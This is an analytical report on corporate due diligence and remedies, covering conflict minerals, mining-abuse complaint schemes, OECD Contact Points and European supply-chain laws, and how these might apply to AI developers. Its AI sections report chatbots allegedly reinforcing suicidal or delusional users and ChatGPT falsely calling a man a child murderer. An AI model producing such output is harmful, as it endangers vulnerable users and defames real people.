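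In a 2018 study that GAO also cites, Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt extended the analysis to 2015 and included more mines. In territories with an average number of gold mines, battles rose by 44%, looting by 51% and violence against civilians by 28% compared with the years before the Act.

Comparisons within Congo may understate the law's effect, because if the law pushed fighters from one territory into the next, violence rose in the comparison group too. In *Good Intentions Gone Bad?*, Bloem (2023) therefore looked at Congo and all its neighbours together, comparing changes over time in places the law covers with changes in places it does not. He estimated that the probability of conflict in Congo roughly doubled through 2016. The number of workers at the 3T mines in his data fell by 42% to 51%, and he suggests that some of the miners who lost their income joined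 armed groups.

GAO's own analysis, which runs to 2022, found no overall fall in violence. In an affected territory with an average number of gold mines, the chance of a violent event in a given month was 43% to 95% higher than before the Act. The SEC objected to parts of the method, but GAO's adjustments did not materially change the findings. *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence* (Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues, 2026) puts the increase at 69%, but it uses almost the same model and data, so it adds little independent confirmation. It does address one serious doubt, that the region may look more violent than before because a new monitoring project began recording violence in 2017. The gold result held without the events that only this project recorded.

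Gold is easy to carry, melt and smuggle, and most Congolese gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia that the SEC rule does not cover. So armed groups had a good reason to move from 3T mines to gold.

The evidence in the law's favor comes from the 3T mines. Bok Baik and colleagues (2024) found that after companies began to file reports, conflict became less likely in territories with these mines, but more likely around gold. Rockmore and colleagues, who found no measurable effect around 3T mines, object that this study starts in 2010 and treats 2014 as the beginning of the policy, so it has no data from before the law. That is a sound objection to using the study to measure the Act's overall effect. But the study may still show whether tracing and reporting reduced conflict after the boycott had already done harm.

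Other evidence suggests modest gains. A Belgian research institute visited 829 mines between 2021 and 2023 and found soldiers, militias or armed criminals interfering at 35% of tin, tantalum and tungsten sites and 55% of gold sites. In a 2020 study, households near mines with tagging schemes reported less interference by undisciplined soldiers than similar households elsewhere, but they did not feel safer.

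It is harder to tell how much of the harm the law caused. The studies define the affected areas largely by Kabila's ban, so they cannot cleanly separate its effects from those of the Act or the buyers' withdrawal. A six-month ban seems a weak explanation for effects that lasted until 2022, though militias that had moved to gold may have had no reason to move back. The buyers' withdrawal was a foreseeable response to the law, since avoiding the region cost less than investigating it.

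Bringing peace is also a lot to expect of a reporting rule, because ethnic conflict, weak government and the involvement of neighbouring states all drive the war. Experts told GAO that they would not expect the rule to reduce violence much by itself. A fairer test would be whether the rule kept militias' ore out of the market.

### Rubaya and the failure of the checks

In April 2024, M23, an armed group that Rwanda's army supports, captured the mines around Rubaya, in Congo, which produce about 15% of the world's tantalum. Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), a year-long investigation by a campaign group, followed the ore, known as coltan, out of the country. Traders pay M23 a tax of $4 a kilo, and UN experts estimate that the group earns $800,000 a month from coltan. The experts also estimated that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes a month into Rwanda between May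 and October 2024. Amnesty International, in allAfrica's *M23 Fighters Abused Miners and Trafficked Gold and Coltan to Rwanda* (2026), reports serious abuses of miners and says the plunder may amount to a war crime.

Four traders told Global Witness that coltan they had smuggled from Rubaya received ITSCI tags, so on paper it came from Rwanda. One said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities and get as many tags as he needed. ITSCI replied that its system works, and pointed to the six coltan exporters it has suspended or expelled since 2024, two of which it later reinstated. Even suspension may not stop the trade. After one exporter was suspended and stopped shipping, a new company at the same address began supplying three of its former customers.

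The smelter audits did no better. Eight smelters in China, Kazakhstan and Thailand processed most of Rwanda's coltan from 2023 to September 2025, and all eight passed RMI audits in 2024 and 2025. Global Witness believes that at least four of them processed ore from Rubaya. Its customs records and interviews with smugglers are strong evidence of the general pattern but weaker evidence about any single shipment. Several of the companies deny the findings, and RMI says Global Witness ignored long delays between mining and delivery.

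But the report also identifies a flaw without relying on the smugglers' word. Suppose a mine can produce ten tonnes a year, and exporters sell eight tonnes in its name to each of three smelters. Each smelter's auditor sees a plausible eight tonnes and misses the total of 24, because auditors usually don't know what other smelters bought from the same mine. Changing who pays the auditors would not solve this. Germany developed a chemical test of the ore's origin that might, but Rwanda has refused to use it.

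Companies still use the audits to answer concerns about their suppliers. When Global Witness asked Samsung about a Chinese smelter that Global Witness had linked to conflict coltan, Samsung replied that it had no concerns and cited the smelter's RMI audit. In 2025, the EU formally recognised RMI's programme, so importers can now rely on it to claim they have met their duties. The United States has moved towards sanctions, and in August 2025 it blacklisted three companies for trading conflict minerals. A Rwandan exporter that had sold to one of them says it had to find another buyer. The sanctions affected a sale, which the reports seldom seem to do, but the coltan still left Rwanda.

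In December 2024, Congo's government filed criminal complaints against Apple's subsidiaries in France and Belgium, accusing them of using looted minerals and deceiving consumers. Apple disputed the claims and said it had already told its suppliers to stop sourcing the four minerals from Congo and Rwanda. French prosecutors dropped the case for lack of evidence, while the Belgian complaint went to an investigating judge. In the same year, according to Global Witness, Apple stopped listing its suppliers in its SEC report.

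The OECD's guidance supports leaving a supplier at once if there is a reasonable risk that it finances an armed group. But leaving two whole countries also takes income from miners whom no militia controls and gives up any influence over how their mines operate. Section 1502 makes leaving the easy choice, because a company that leaves has little left to report and avoids the expense of tracing minerals and the risk of getting it wrong. Under the Bangladesh Accord, by contrast, brands had to help factories afford their repairs.

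### From the mine to an AI model

All four minerals go into AI hardware. Tantalum is the most important here, because manufacturers use it in capacitors, small components that steady the power to chips. Tin goes into solder, gold into connectors, and tungsten into the contacts inside chips. *Conflict Coltan, AI Demand and the Risk of Runaway Harm* (2026), a Global Witness press release on allAfrica, cites industry reports that AI servers are increasing demand for tantalum capacitors. It warns that higher prices would make a mine like Rubaya more valuable to whoever holds it by force.

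An AI developer that rents its computing power is about eight transactions away from the miner. The miner sells to a trader, who sells to an exporter in Kigali. The ore passes through an international dealer to a smelter, and the metal goes to a capacitor maker, a server assembler and finally a cloud provider, which rents the servers to the developer. Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon all report smelters in their supply chains that Global Witness links to Rubaya. This does not show that any particular server contains conflict coltan, and after smelting nobody could prove whether it does.

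The developer may have nothing to report under Section 1502, which applies to products that a listed company makes or has made for it. Rented computing is not such a product. SEC staff said in 2013 that equipment a company keeps to provide a service does not count either, which seems to exempt chips that a developer designs for its own data centres. Representatives of filing companies told GAO that only the largest buyers have enough purchasing power to make suppliers cooperate. In this supply chain, those buyers are mainly the chip designers and cloud companies. If a law extended the duty to developers, the cheapest way to comply would be to collect the cloud provider's mineral reports, which rest on the same smelter audits that satisfied Samsung.

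## Do complaint mechanisms give people a remedy?

Section 1502 only requires companies to report, so it gives nothing to a miner robbed by a militia at Rubaya. The Guiding Principles also call for remedies. Outside the courts, people harmed by a company can seek a remedy from the company itself or through a government office. Both routes have produced some remedies, but most were small or slow, and the better ones tended to come from companies that also faced a lawsuit or a scandal.

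### Eight criteria

Guiding Principle 31 sets criteria for any complaint mechanism outside the courts. Shift, a non-profit that specialises in the Principles, lists all eight. The mechanism should be:

- legitimate, so that the people who need it trust it and somebody answers for its fairness
- accessible, which includes help for people who face barriers such as language, cost or fear of reprisals
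- predictable, with known stages, time frames and possible outcomes
- equitable, so that complainants have the information and advice they need to take part on fair terms
- transparent about the progress of each case and about its own performance
- compatible with human rights in the outcomes it reaches
- a source of learning, so that the company prevents the next case
- based on dialogue with the people affected, if a company runs it

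The last criterion addresses a problem found only in company mechanisms, where the company is both the accused and the judge. The UN's commentary on the principle says a company cannot legitimately decide such complaints alone. The company should try to agree on a solution with the complainant, and an independent third party should rule if they can't agree. But a company mechanism is easy to reach and can pay people quickly.

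State-backed mechanisms have no stake in the outcome, but their powers vary widely. A data protection authority can order a company to change its conduct, and the German regulator that takes complaints under the supply chain act can fine companies. The OECD's National Contact Points cannot order changes or impose fines.

### Porgera

The best-studied company mechanism is the one Barrick Gold, a Canadian mining company, set up at its Porgera gold mine in Papua New Guinea. Security guards at the mine had raped and beaten local people for several years. After repeated pressure from local and international groups, Barrick acknowledged the sexual violence and began an internal investigation in 2010. It opened a programme for survivors in 2012.

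It was a serious effort on paper. Barrick hired Cardno, a consultancy with experience in the country, to handle the claims. According to EnviroSociety's *Olgeta Meri Igat Raits?* (2016), two prominent women's rights advocates headed the association that supervised the work: Ume Wainetti, who led the national committee on family and sexual violence, and Dame Carol Kidu, who was behind important legislation for women and girls.

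Barrick's programme at its mine in Papua New Guinea accepted claims from women whom the mine's own employees had sexually assaulted. It did not cover women assaulted by the police who also guarded the mine, men whom guards had beaten, or the families of people guards had shot. Successful claimants could receive money, counselling, healthcare and help starting a small business. Barrick offered most of them less than $6,000 each, according to Harvard Law School's *Company's remedies for rape in Papua New Guinea deeply flawed*.

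To accept Barrick's offer, a woman had to sign away her right to bring a civil claim against Barrick or the mine in any country, though she could still make a criminal complaint. In a 2013 opinion on this waiver, the UN human rights office found no outright ban on waivers in international standards, but said that companies should presume against them as far as possible. Barrick reasonably wanted to avoid paying twice for the same injury, but it could have done so by deducting its payment from any later damages.

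Eleven women turned the packages down and prepared to sue with the help of EarthRights International, an American legal group. Barrick settled with them in 2015. They got the programme's package plus a further payment, whose amount is confidential. Barrick then topped up the packages of women who had already signed. So the women with lawyers did better than the others, and probably raised the others' payments too.

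Two outside reviews reached conflicting verdicts. *Righting Wrongs?* (2015), by the human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard law schools, rests on a three-year study and interviews with dozens of survivors. The clinics concluded that the effort to compensate 120 survivors was "flawed from the start", in the words of Columbia Law School's announcement, and fell far short of international standards. Enodo Rights, a consulting firm, judged in *Pillar III on the Ground* (2016) that the women had received remedies that were "equitable, even generous" under international law. Barrick paid for Enodo's research and has since quoted the favourable part. MiningWatch Canada called Enodo's report biased in *Barrick Consultant Delivers Biased Report on Inequitable Remedy Mechanism for Rape Victims*. EarthRights International, however, praised Enodo for publishing the answers of 62 women who had used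 the programme.

The reviewers disagree mainly about the payments, partly because they judged them by different standards. Enodo compared them with international precedent, which often awards little. The clinics considered what the women had suffered and how long they had waited. The reviewers largely agree about the process. The programme was well intentioned and had respected supervisors, but Enodo found that it had exposed women to a procedure that they did not understand and that failed to protect them, and that many ended up stigmatised and abused. Because Barrick was paying Enodo, the consultant had little reason to exaggerate these problems, which makes this the best-supported finding about Porgera.

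### North Mara

Similar problems arose at North Mara, a gold mine in Tanzania owned by a Barrick subsidiary called African Barrick Gold and later Acacia. Villagers enter the site to search waste rock for gold, and police who guard the mine under an agreement with the company have shot many of them. Nine villagers sued the subsidiary in London in 2013 and settled in 2015 on confidential terms.

The mine also ran its own complaint mechanism and rebuilt it after criticism. RAID, a British group that investigates companies, studied the new version and concluded in 2019 that it still lacked independence from the mine. In 2022, another group of Tanzanians sued Barrick itself in Ontario, where it has its headquarters. A judge ruled in November 2024 that the case did not belong in Ontario's courts, and the claimants appealed. If a foreign court turns villagers away, the company's mechanism may be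 their only realistic source of compensation, which makes its lack of independence more serious.

### How a Contact Point handles a complaint

Fifty-two governments have a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies and takes complaints about breaches. Suppose a union at the jacket factory complains about the retailer's delivery dates. If the complaint involves more than one country, the countries' Contact Points first agree on which will lead. The office handling the complaint makes an initial assessment of whether the issues deserve further examination. If they do, it offers "good offices", usually mediation, which the retailer can refuse. It then publishes a final statement, which may include recommendations and, in some countries, a finding that the retailer broke the guidelines. Later it should check what the retailer did in response.

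The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) reports that the offices received a record 120 complaints in 2025 and closed 56.

| Stage | Complaints closed in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Closed | 56 |
| Accepted after initial assessment | 30 |
| Went to mediation | About 12 |
| Ended in agreement | 7 |

One in eight closed complaints ended in agreement. Only a quarter of the mediated cases did, so some of the seven agreements must have been reached without mediation. The average case took 29 months, about twice as long as the OECD recommends. The most common obstacle to agreement was companies declining mediation.

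Weak complaints explain part of the low success rate. Individuals filed half of the closed cases, and the offices accepted only 39% of theirs, compared with 86% of those from non-governmental organisations. But an agreement may contain only a new policy or a promise of further talks, so fewer than one complainant in eight probably received a remedy. The OECD does not publish how many complainants receive one. In its 2015 study *Remedy Remains Rare*, OECD Watch, a network of groups that help people to file complaints, judged that 14% of 250 complaints over 15 years had brought some measure of remedy, and that 1% had directly improved conditions for the victims. In *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024*, it counted three agreements for the year, plus one that the parties reached outside the process.

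A finding against a company doesn't guarantee a remedy. The offices ruled on seven cases in 2025 and found a breach in every one. One ruling concerned Telenor, a Norwegian telecoms company that sold its business in Myanmar after the military coup. More than 470 local organisations had complained through a Dutch research group in 2021 about how the company was leaving. Mediation produced a plan to explore a fund for people whose digital records put them at risk, but the talks broke down. In December 2025, more than four years after the complaint, the Norwegian office found Telenor's due diligence insufficient and recommended that it keep discussing the fund.

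The offices don't always check whether companies comply. They planned follow-up in 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported on recommendations in only six cases. Two companies had carried out all the recommendations and two had carried out none. In the other two cases, the office recorded both sides' views and drew no conclusion.

### Panguna

The strongest case for the process comes from Bougainville, an island region of Papua New Guinea. A subsidiary of the mining company Rio Tinto ran the Panguna copper and gold mine there from 1972 and discharged more than a billion tonnes of waste into local rivers. Only about 1% of the $2 billion it earned went to the island's people, according to Internazionale's *Bonifica a Bougainville* (2026). Violent protests over the damage and the money closed the mine in 1989. The civil war that followed lasted ten years and killed about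 15,000 people. Rio Tinto gave away its shares in 2016 and denied that it had any duty to clean up.

In September 2020 the Human Rights Law Centre, an Australian legal group, complained to Australia's Contact Point on behalf of 156 residents. In the talks that followed, Rio Tinto agreed in 2021 to fund an independent assessment of the damage. The assessors reported in December 2024 that people faced serious dangers from polluted rivers, floods and collapsing structures, and Rio Tinto accepted their findings. On 16 November 2026 the company pledged $250 million over the coming years to a fund to address the mine's environmental and human rights impacts. It will set up the fund with Bougainville's government and Bougainville Copper, its former subsidiary (Smith, 2026, *Rio Tinto to contribute $250 million to fund addressing Bougainville mine legacy*).

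The complaint achieved far more than most do, even though Rio Tinto said it owed nothing and no court ordered it to pay. But the Contact Point was only partly responsible. Rio Tinto had destroyed ancient Aboriginal rock shelters at Juukan Gorge in Australia four months before the complaint and badly needed to repair its reputation. Thousands of islanders also joined a class action against it in 2024. The complainants had specialist lawyers, and the damage was easy to see along the river.

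The $250 million is also still only a pledge, and the work may cost more than $1 billion. Bougainville's government owns most of Bougainville Copper and wants to reopen the mine. In September 2026, attackers assaulted staff at a mining camp at Panguna, and the region's president said he would press ahead with the restart despite opposition from some groups, according to The Straits Times' *Attack hits Panguna camp as Bougainville backs copper mine restart* (2026). Villagers who oppose a new mine may not trust a clean-up fund that the mine's owner helps to run.

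### Who would complain about an AI model?

The people who could bring a complaint against a frontier developer differ across the four groups of harm.

| Harm | Possible complainant | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| To suppliers' workers and communities | A data labeller, a miner or a data centre's neighbour, or a union for them | Other companies stand between them and the developer |
| To users | The user or a relative | They may have the conversation but must show that it caused the harm |
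| To people affected by a customer's use | A rejected job applicant, or someone the police misidentify | They may not know that a model was involved, or whose |
| Large-scale misuse or loss of control | Nobody in particular beforehand, perhaps thousands of people afterwards | There is no injury to remedy until prevention has failed |

Data labellers have the most familiar kind of claim, and some have already gone to court. For large-scale harm, a Contact Point has one advantage over a court, which is that any interested person or organisation can file a complaint, not only victims. Poor due diligence is itself a ground for complaint, and 85 of the 120 submissions in 2025 raised it. A campaign group could therefore complain that a developer had not properly assessed whether its model helps people make biological weapons, even if nobody had yet used the model that way. If the complaint succeeded,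 the developer might improve its assessment, but the Contact Point could only recommend that it do so.

The developers' own channels mostly deal with personal data and objectionable content. OpenAI lets people without an account ask it to remove their personal information from ChatGPT's answers. Anthropic has a separate privacy policy for non-users, who can ask it to correct or delete their data. Google has a web form for anyone to request the removal of content, including Gemini's output, on legal grounds. xAI takes privacy requests, and people can report its chatbot Grok's posts on the social network X through X's ordinary reporting tools. None of the four publicly offers a process for investigating harm to outsiders and compensating them, which Barrick at least attempted. For example, an applicant rejected by a customer's software would find no obvious form for a complaint.

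The channels have performed poorly even on personal data. In 2024 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, complained on behalf of a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI had refused to correct or erase the error and said correction was impossible, according to The Star's *OpenAI's ChatGPT targeted in Austrian privacy complaint* (2024). In a more serious later case, ChatGPT told a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, that he had murdered two of his children. The answers stopped after OpenAI updated the system, but Holmen and noyb still worry that the model retains the false information, and they took the case to Norway's data protection authority, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* reports. In May 2026 Canada's federal privacy commissioner and three provincial counterparts found that OpenAI had broken privacy laws. They found, among other things, that users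 lacked adequate means to correct or remove their information, according to Gülen (2026), in *Canada finds OpenAI violated national privacy laws*.

A complainant must also work out which company to complain about, and where. In its 2025 complaint, noyb argued that OpenAI's American parent, not its Irish office in a shared Dublin building, controls the models. Edelson PC's San Francisco lawsuit, *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), names four OpenAI entities and the chief executive, Sam Altman, as defendants.

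Nobody appears to have taken a frontier developer to a Contact Point over its models. The OECD includes AI companies in its information and communication sector, which drew 13 complaints in 2025, nearly double its usual share, but it describes none against a frontier developer. In the closest published case, the Dutch Contact Point found in May 2025 that Uber had fallen short of the guidelines in how it blocks drivers' accounts, given the risks of algorithmic decisions and allegations of racial bias. That complaint took four years, and Uber and the drivers' alliance could not agree on terms for mediation.

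A complaint against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI would probably go to the American Contact Point, since the office in a company's home country usually leads. The American office offers mediation but does not rule on whether a company broke the guidelines. A developer that refused to take part would risk little more than a critical statement.

### Why harm is harder to prove

The women at Porgera could say who had attacked them and where. A job applicant rejected by a recruitment program would find it harder to show that an AI model caused the rejection. The employer chose the criteria, a software firm built the program on a developer's model and wrote the model's instructions, and a manager may have looked at the result. The applicant needs records from the employer, the software firm and the developer, and perhaps none of them kept the whole sequence. If the developer has since replaced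 the model, an expert cannot simply run the job application through the old one again.

She also has to show that she would otherwise have got the job. Testing thousands of applications might prove that the program marks down older people as a group, but it would not prove that. Group evidence can be enough for a discrimination claim, and in May 2025 an American judge let older applicants suing the software company Workday invite others to join a collective suit. But Workday sells the hiring software. The maker of a general-purpose model used in such software could reply that it never saw the job, the applicants or the employer's criteria. It could use this to argue that it is only linked to the discrimination and so owes her no remedy.

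Remedy is even harder to get for military uses. *Big tech companies allegedly complicit in war crimes amid Israel's war*, from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, says Microsoft reportedly gave the Israeli military large-scale access to OpenAI's GPT-4. It also reports allegations that AI systems were used in targeting decisions. A family that lost someone in an air strike would need to show that GPT-4 influenced the choice of target. Only the military has that evidence, and it has strong reasons to keep it secret.

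### The wrongful-death suits

Some families have gone straight to court when a relative died after long conversations with a chatbot. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son took his own life, sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google in Florida in October 2024. In May 2025 the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that its technology went into the product. The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests that a company may be liable even when another firm's name is on the chatbot. The two companies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms.

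The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, and seven more suits followed in November. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, saying that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. As of early 2026, these cases had not gone to trial, and no jury had decided whether a chatbot's answers had caused a death.

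The lawsuits seem to have changed products before any verdict. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and in November 2025 Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Regulators and senators were also pressing the companies at the time, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the lawsuits. But Character.AI lost users because of its ban, which makes the ban a better example of a changed decision than any known result of the developers' complaint forms.

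Most of these cases involve a user who left a record of the conversations, but Suzanne Adams was not the user in hers. Her son killed her and then himself. Her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions about her. The estate says OpenAI declined to hand over the full conversations. A court, unlike a Contact Point, can order the company to produce them.

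## What happens to companies that break Europe's due diligence laws?

A National Contact Point can only recommend that a company change its conduct. In France a judge can order the change and award damages, and in Germany a regulator can impose fines. So far neither system has cost companies much. A French court first ordered a company to pay damages nine years after the law passed, and the company owed about €88,000 in all. The German regulator imposed no fines in 2024, and its ministry has since told it to hold back. Workers have still won back pay and union recognition by invoking the German law, mostly without a ruling.

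### Whom the laws cover and what a breach can cost

| | France: duty of vigilance law (2017) | Germany: supply chain act (in force since 2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Headquarters in France, with at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide | Based in Germany, with more than 1,000 employees there |
| Main duty | Publish a vigilance plan and carry it out | Analyse risks, prevent and remedy violations, run a complaints procedure |
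| Whose conduct counts | The company, its subsidiaries, and subcontractors and suppliers with an established relationship | The company and its direct suppliers, and indirect suppliers if there are signs of a violation |
| Who enforces it | Courts, when somebody sues | A federal regulator |
| Possible cost of a breach | A court order and damages | Fines and, after a large fine, exclusion from public contracts |

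The law firm Debevoise's *French Duty of Vigilance Law* (2026) lists the five parts of a French vigilance plan: a map of the risks, procedures for checking subsidiaries and suppliers, measures to prevent harm, a channel for alerts, and a system for monitoring the results. A union or campaign group that finds a plan inadequate can send the company a formal notice. If the company has not complied after three months, the group can ask a court to order compliance. France's parliament also wanted a civil fine of up to €10 million, but the Constitutional Council struck it out in 2017, before the law took effect.

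No French authority checks the plans. In *Is Mandatory Human Rights and Environmental Due Diligence a Paper Tiger?*, Rouas (2023) noted that the government had not published a list of the companies covered. Campaign groups drew up their own list and found that 17% of the companies on it had published no plan.

In Germany, the Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the due diligence act. The act allows fines of up to €8 million, or up to 2% of worldwide turnover for companies that turn over more than €400 million a year. Public authorities are also supposed to exclude companies fined above a set level from their contracts for a time. The act gives victims no right to damages, so they need another legal basis to claim compensation.

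It is unclear how many companies the German act covers. Germany's federal government put the number at about 5,200 (Bundesregierung, 2025), while *The Impact of Due Diligence Legislation* (Schufft, 2026), a report for the advocacy groups Germanwatch and Misereor, gives about 2,900. Germany publishes no list of the companies covered, so a seamstress who wants to complain must first work out which German company buys her jackets, and then whether the act applies to it.

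Norway's Transparency Act, in force since July 2022, relies more on questions from the public. As passed, it covers companies that meet two of three thresholds (50 employees, 70 million kroner in revenue and 35 million kroner in assets), so it reaches much smaller businesses than the French and German laws. It also covers foreign companies of that size that sell in Norway and owe tax there. Covered companies must carry out due diligence on the OECD model and publish an account of it every year. Anybody can write to a company and ask how it deals with a particular harm, and the company normally has three weeks to answer. Norway's Consumer Authority can order a company to comply and penalise it for ignoring the order. It can also punish repeated failures to report or to answer questions, but not poor due diligence as such. Like the German act, the Norwegian one creates no right to damages.

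### La Poste and the risk map

The first French judgment on the content of a vigilance plan concerned La Poste, the postal group. The union SUD PTT had sued over conditions at La Poste's subcontractors, some of which employed undocumented migrants. On 5 December 2023, the Paris Judicial Court found that La Poste had described its risks too generally for a reader to tell which were the most serious or where they arose. It ordered the group to draw up a proper risk map and base its subcontractor checks on it. The Paris Court of Appeal upheld the order on 17 June 2025.

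The judges treated the risk map as the basis of the plan, because a company can't direct its checks, complaint channels or preventive measures at a risk it hasn't identified. They did not tell La Poste which measures to take against illegal work. The union therefore got a better plan and stronger grounds for its next complaint, but the ruling did not directly change how subcontractors treated their workers.

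### Yves Rocher and the first damages

In January 2018, the Petrol-İş union began recruiting at a Turkish cosmetics factory owned by the French group Yves Rocher. Within a few months, 157 of the 379 workers had joined. The factory challenged the union's right to represent them and dismissed 132 employees, many of whom had taken part in the campaign. Turkish labour authorities called it anti-union repression. The parent company commissioned an audit and changed the local management, and in March 2019 a settlement covered 126 of the dismissed workers. According to *The Yves Rocher Judgment*, by Bright, da Graça Pires and Jouen, the union and two French organisations, Sherpa and ActionAid France, then sent a formal notice in 2020 and sued in 2022, eventually alongside 81 former workers.

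On 12 March 2026, the Paris Judicial Court rejected Yves Rocher's argument that Turkish law should apply because the workers lost their jobs in Turkey. The court classed the vigilance law as an overriding mandatory rule, which a French court applies even when the ordinary rules point to foreign law. Without that classification, the law would be nearly useless against harm abroad, which Parliament passed it mainly to address.

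The court faulted the parent company for its 2017 and 2018 vigilance plans, not for the dismissals themselves. The plans analysed risks at suppliers and subcontractors but left out the group's own subsidiaries. Yves Rocher said it had started with the businesses it controlled least and planned to add subsidiaries from 2019. The court accepted that a company may rank its risks, as the Guiding Principles allow. But a company has to assess all its risks before ranking them, and Yves Rocher had left out its subsidiaries without assessing them. Neither its code of conduct nor its later efforts to repair the damage cured the fault.

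Causation was the harder question. When the Constitutional Council reviewed the law in 2017, it said that a company is liable only if its breach directly caused the damage. Yves Rocher pointed out that local managers had dismissed the workers, and argued that a better plan would at most have made the dismissals less likely. The court instead asked whether the parent company could have prevented the dismissals by complying with the law.

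It answered yes, for two reasons. First, Yves Rocher had enough information to see the risk. An audit before it bought the factory in 2012 had warned that Turkish companies tended to obstruct unions, international bodies had reported the same problem, and internal messages from April 2018 mentioned the tensions. Second, the company had the power to act, as its intervention after the dismissals showed.

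Critics say this reasoning comes close to presuming causation whenever a plan omits a foreseeable risk. They also object, as Bright and colleagues report, that the court used the company's remedial steps as evidence against it. The first criticism has some force, since listing a risk in a plan does not stop a factory manager from sacking people. But Yves Rocher owned the factory and could give its managers orders. The same inference would be much weaker for a supplier several contracts away. The second criticism matters less than it seems, because the settlement that helped to prove the company's power also ended most of the claims.

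The court barred the claims of 72 of the 81 workers because they had signed the 2019 settlement, which covered all claims arising from their employment and dismissal. French law compensates people for their actual loss, and the judges held that the settlement had already compensated these workers for theirs. In *The Promise and the Limits of the Yves Rocher Judgement* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), the lawyer Pınar Kara calls this the most dangerous part of the judgment. She argues that the settlement dealt with the Turkish employer's duties under labour law, whereas the French company had broken a separate duty. She finds it especially hard to accept that a payment for losing a job also made up for the violation of a basic right.

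Kara's objection seems right about the incentives. A dismissed worker can rarely afford to refuse money now and wait years for a French judgment, so a company can buy off most future claimants cheaply. The court could have avoided double payment by deducting the settlement from any award, as Barrick could have done at Porgera.

Of the nine workers left, one had already won in a Turkish court and two had not shown any harm beyond what had already been put right. The other six received €8,000 each, made up of €5,000 for the violation of their union rights and €3,000 for lost income. The claimants had asked for €70,000 each, according to Clifford Chance's *French court awards first-ever damages under the French Duty of Vigilance Law*, and the judges gave little explanation for the lower figure. The union received €40,000, and the two French organisations received the symbolic euro each had requested.

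The damages come to €88,002. At the same rate, the 72 barred workers would have received another €576,000, still a small sum for an international cosmetics group. The six workers waited almost eight years, and Yves Rocher had sold the factory in 2024, so ordering it to treat the union better would have been pointless. The judgment matters mostly for later cases, because it established that a gap in a risk map can make a parent company liable for harm in another country. The company had the right to appeal.

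### TotalEnergies and its customers' emissions

Campaign groups and several French towns sued the oil company TotalEnergies in 2020. A Paris court rejected the case on procedural grounds in 2023, and the Court of Appeal revived it a year later. On 25 June 2026, the Paris Judicial Court ruled that the company's plan was incomplete because it covered emissions from the company's own operations and the energy it buys, but left out those from customers burning its oil and gas, known as Scope 3 emissions.

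TotalEnergies argued that climate change has too many causes to fall under the vigilance law. The court replied that the law requires a company to act on the risks its own activities contribute to, though it does not hold one company responsible for all of humanity's emissions. It counted customers' emissions among those risks because they have an established causal link to the company's energy production and the company can influence them. The judges used TotalEnergies' own published reports to show that it could manage these emissions.

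The court gave TotalEnergies six months to add the emissions to its risk map, along with measures to reduce them. It refused to order carbon neutrality by 2050, holding that "it is not for the Court to set TotalEnergies a target". The company announced in July that it would appeal. The order applies in the meantime, so the new plan is due around the end of 2026.

### Would the same reasoning cover the use of an AI model?

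The French law does not list customers among a company's business partners, but the court in the TotalEnergies case treated customers' use of a product as part of the producer's own activities if the use causes harm and the producer can influence it. This could matter a great deal to an AI developer, which might otherwise say that it is only linked to what its customers do. If another court followed the judgment, the developer would have to identify harmful uses as its own risks.

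A developer usually has more influence over how people use its product than an oil company does. TotalEnergies can change what it sells, but it can't stop drivers from burning petrol they have already bought. A developer that runs a model on servers it controls can refuse a request, watch for abuse and close a customer's account. It loses most of this control if it lets people download the model, though it still decides whether to allow downloads. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about accounts they have closed for misuse, and a claimant could cite these as the court cited TotalEnergies' reports.

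Causation is more difficult. Burning is the normal use of fuel, and every litre emits a known amount of carbon dioxide, but most uses of an AI model do no harm, and a fraudster who misuses one makes a separate choice. The comparison works best where ordinary use does harm at a measurable rate, as when a model that screens job applications marks down older people, and worst for a rare, deliberate attack, even though that could be the gravest harm. In such a case, a claimant might turn to Yves Rocher, where the court asked whether the company knew enough to foresee the harm and had the power to prevent it.

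Even a successful claim might change little at first. The court told TotalEnergies to write down a risk and adopt measures, but let the company choose the measures. A developer that already publishes safety assessments could copy much of them into a vigilance plan. It would face more pressure later if it named a risk in its plan, did little about it, and someone then suffered that harm, because the plan would show that it had known about the risk. This law covers only companies with headquarters in France, so it doesn't apply to the leading American developers. The Court of Appeal may also still reject the court's reasoning.

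### The German regulator and its ministry

A regulator should have advantages over the French system because it can demand documents and inspect a company without waiting for a victim who has a lawyer. Germany's regulator, BAFA, carried out 851 checks on its own initiative in 2024, according to the law firm ADVANT Beiten's *Update of German Act on Corporate Due Diligence Obligations in Supply Chains* (2025). It also dealt with 314 complaints and tips, of which only 48 concerned the act. BAFA opened 18 proceedings that could have led to fines and issued nine warnings, but imposed no fines.

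BAFA's explanation was that most companies took their duties very seriously and had implemented the act well or very well. That may be true of what it checked, which was mainly whether companies had put somebody in charge of risk management, set up a complaints procedure, and begun regular risk analyses. It did not examine their annual reports in detail. The consultancy Systain looked at the reports. Almost half of the companies said they had found no risks in their own operations or among their direct suppliers, according to Schufft, who reasonably doubts that this is true of large international businesses.

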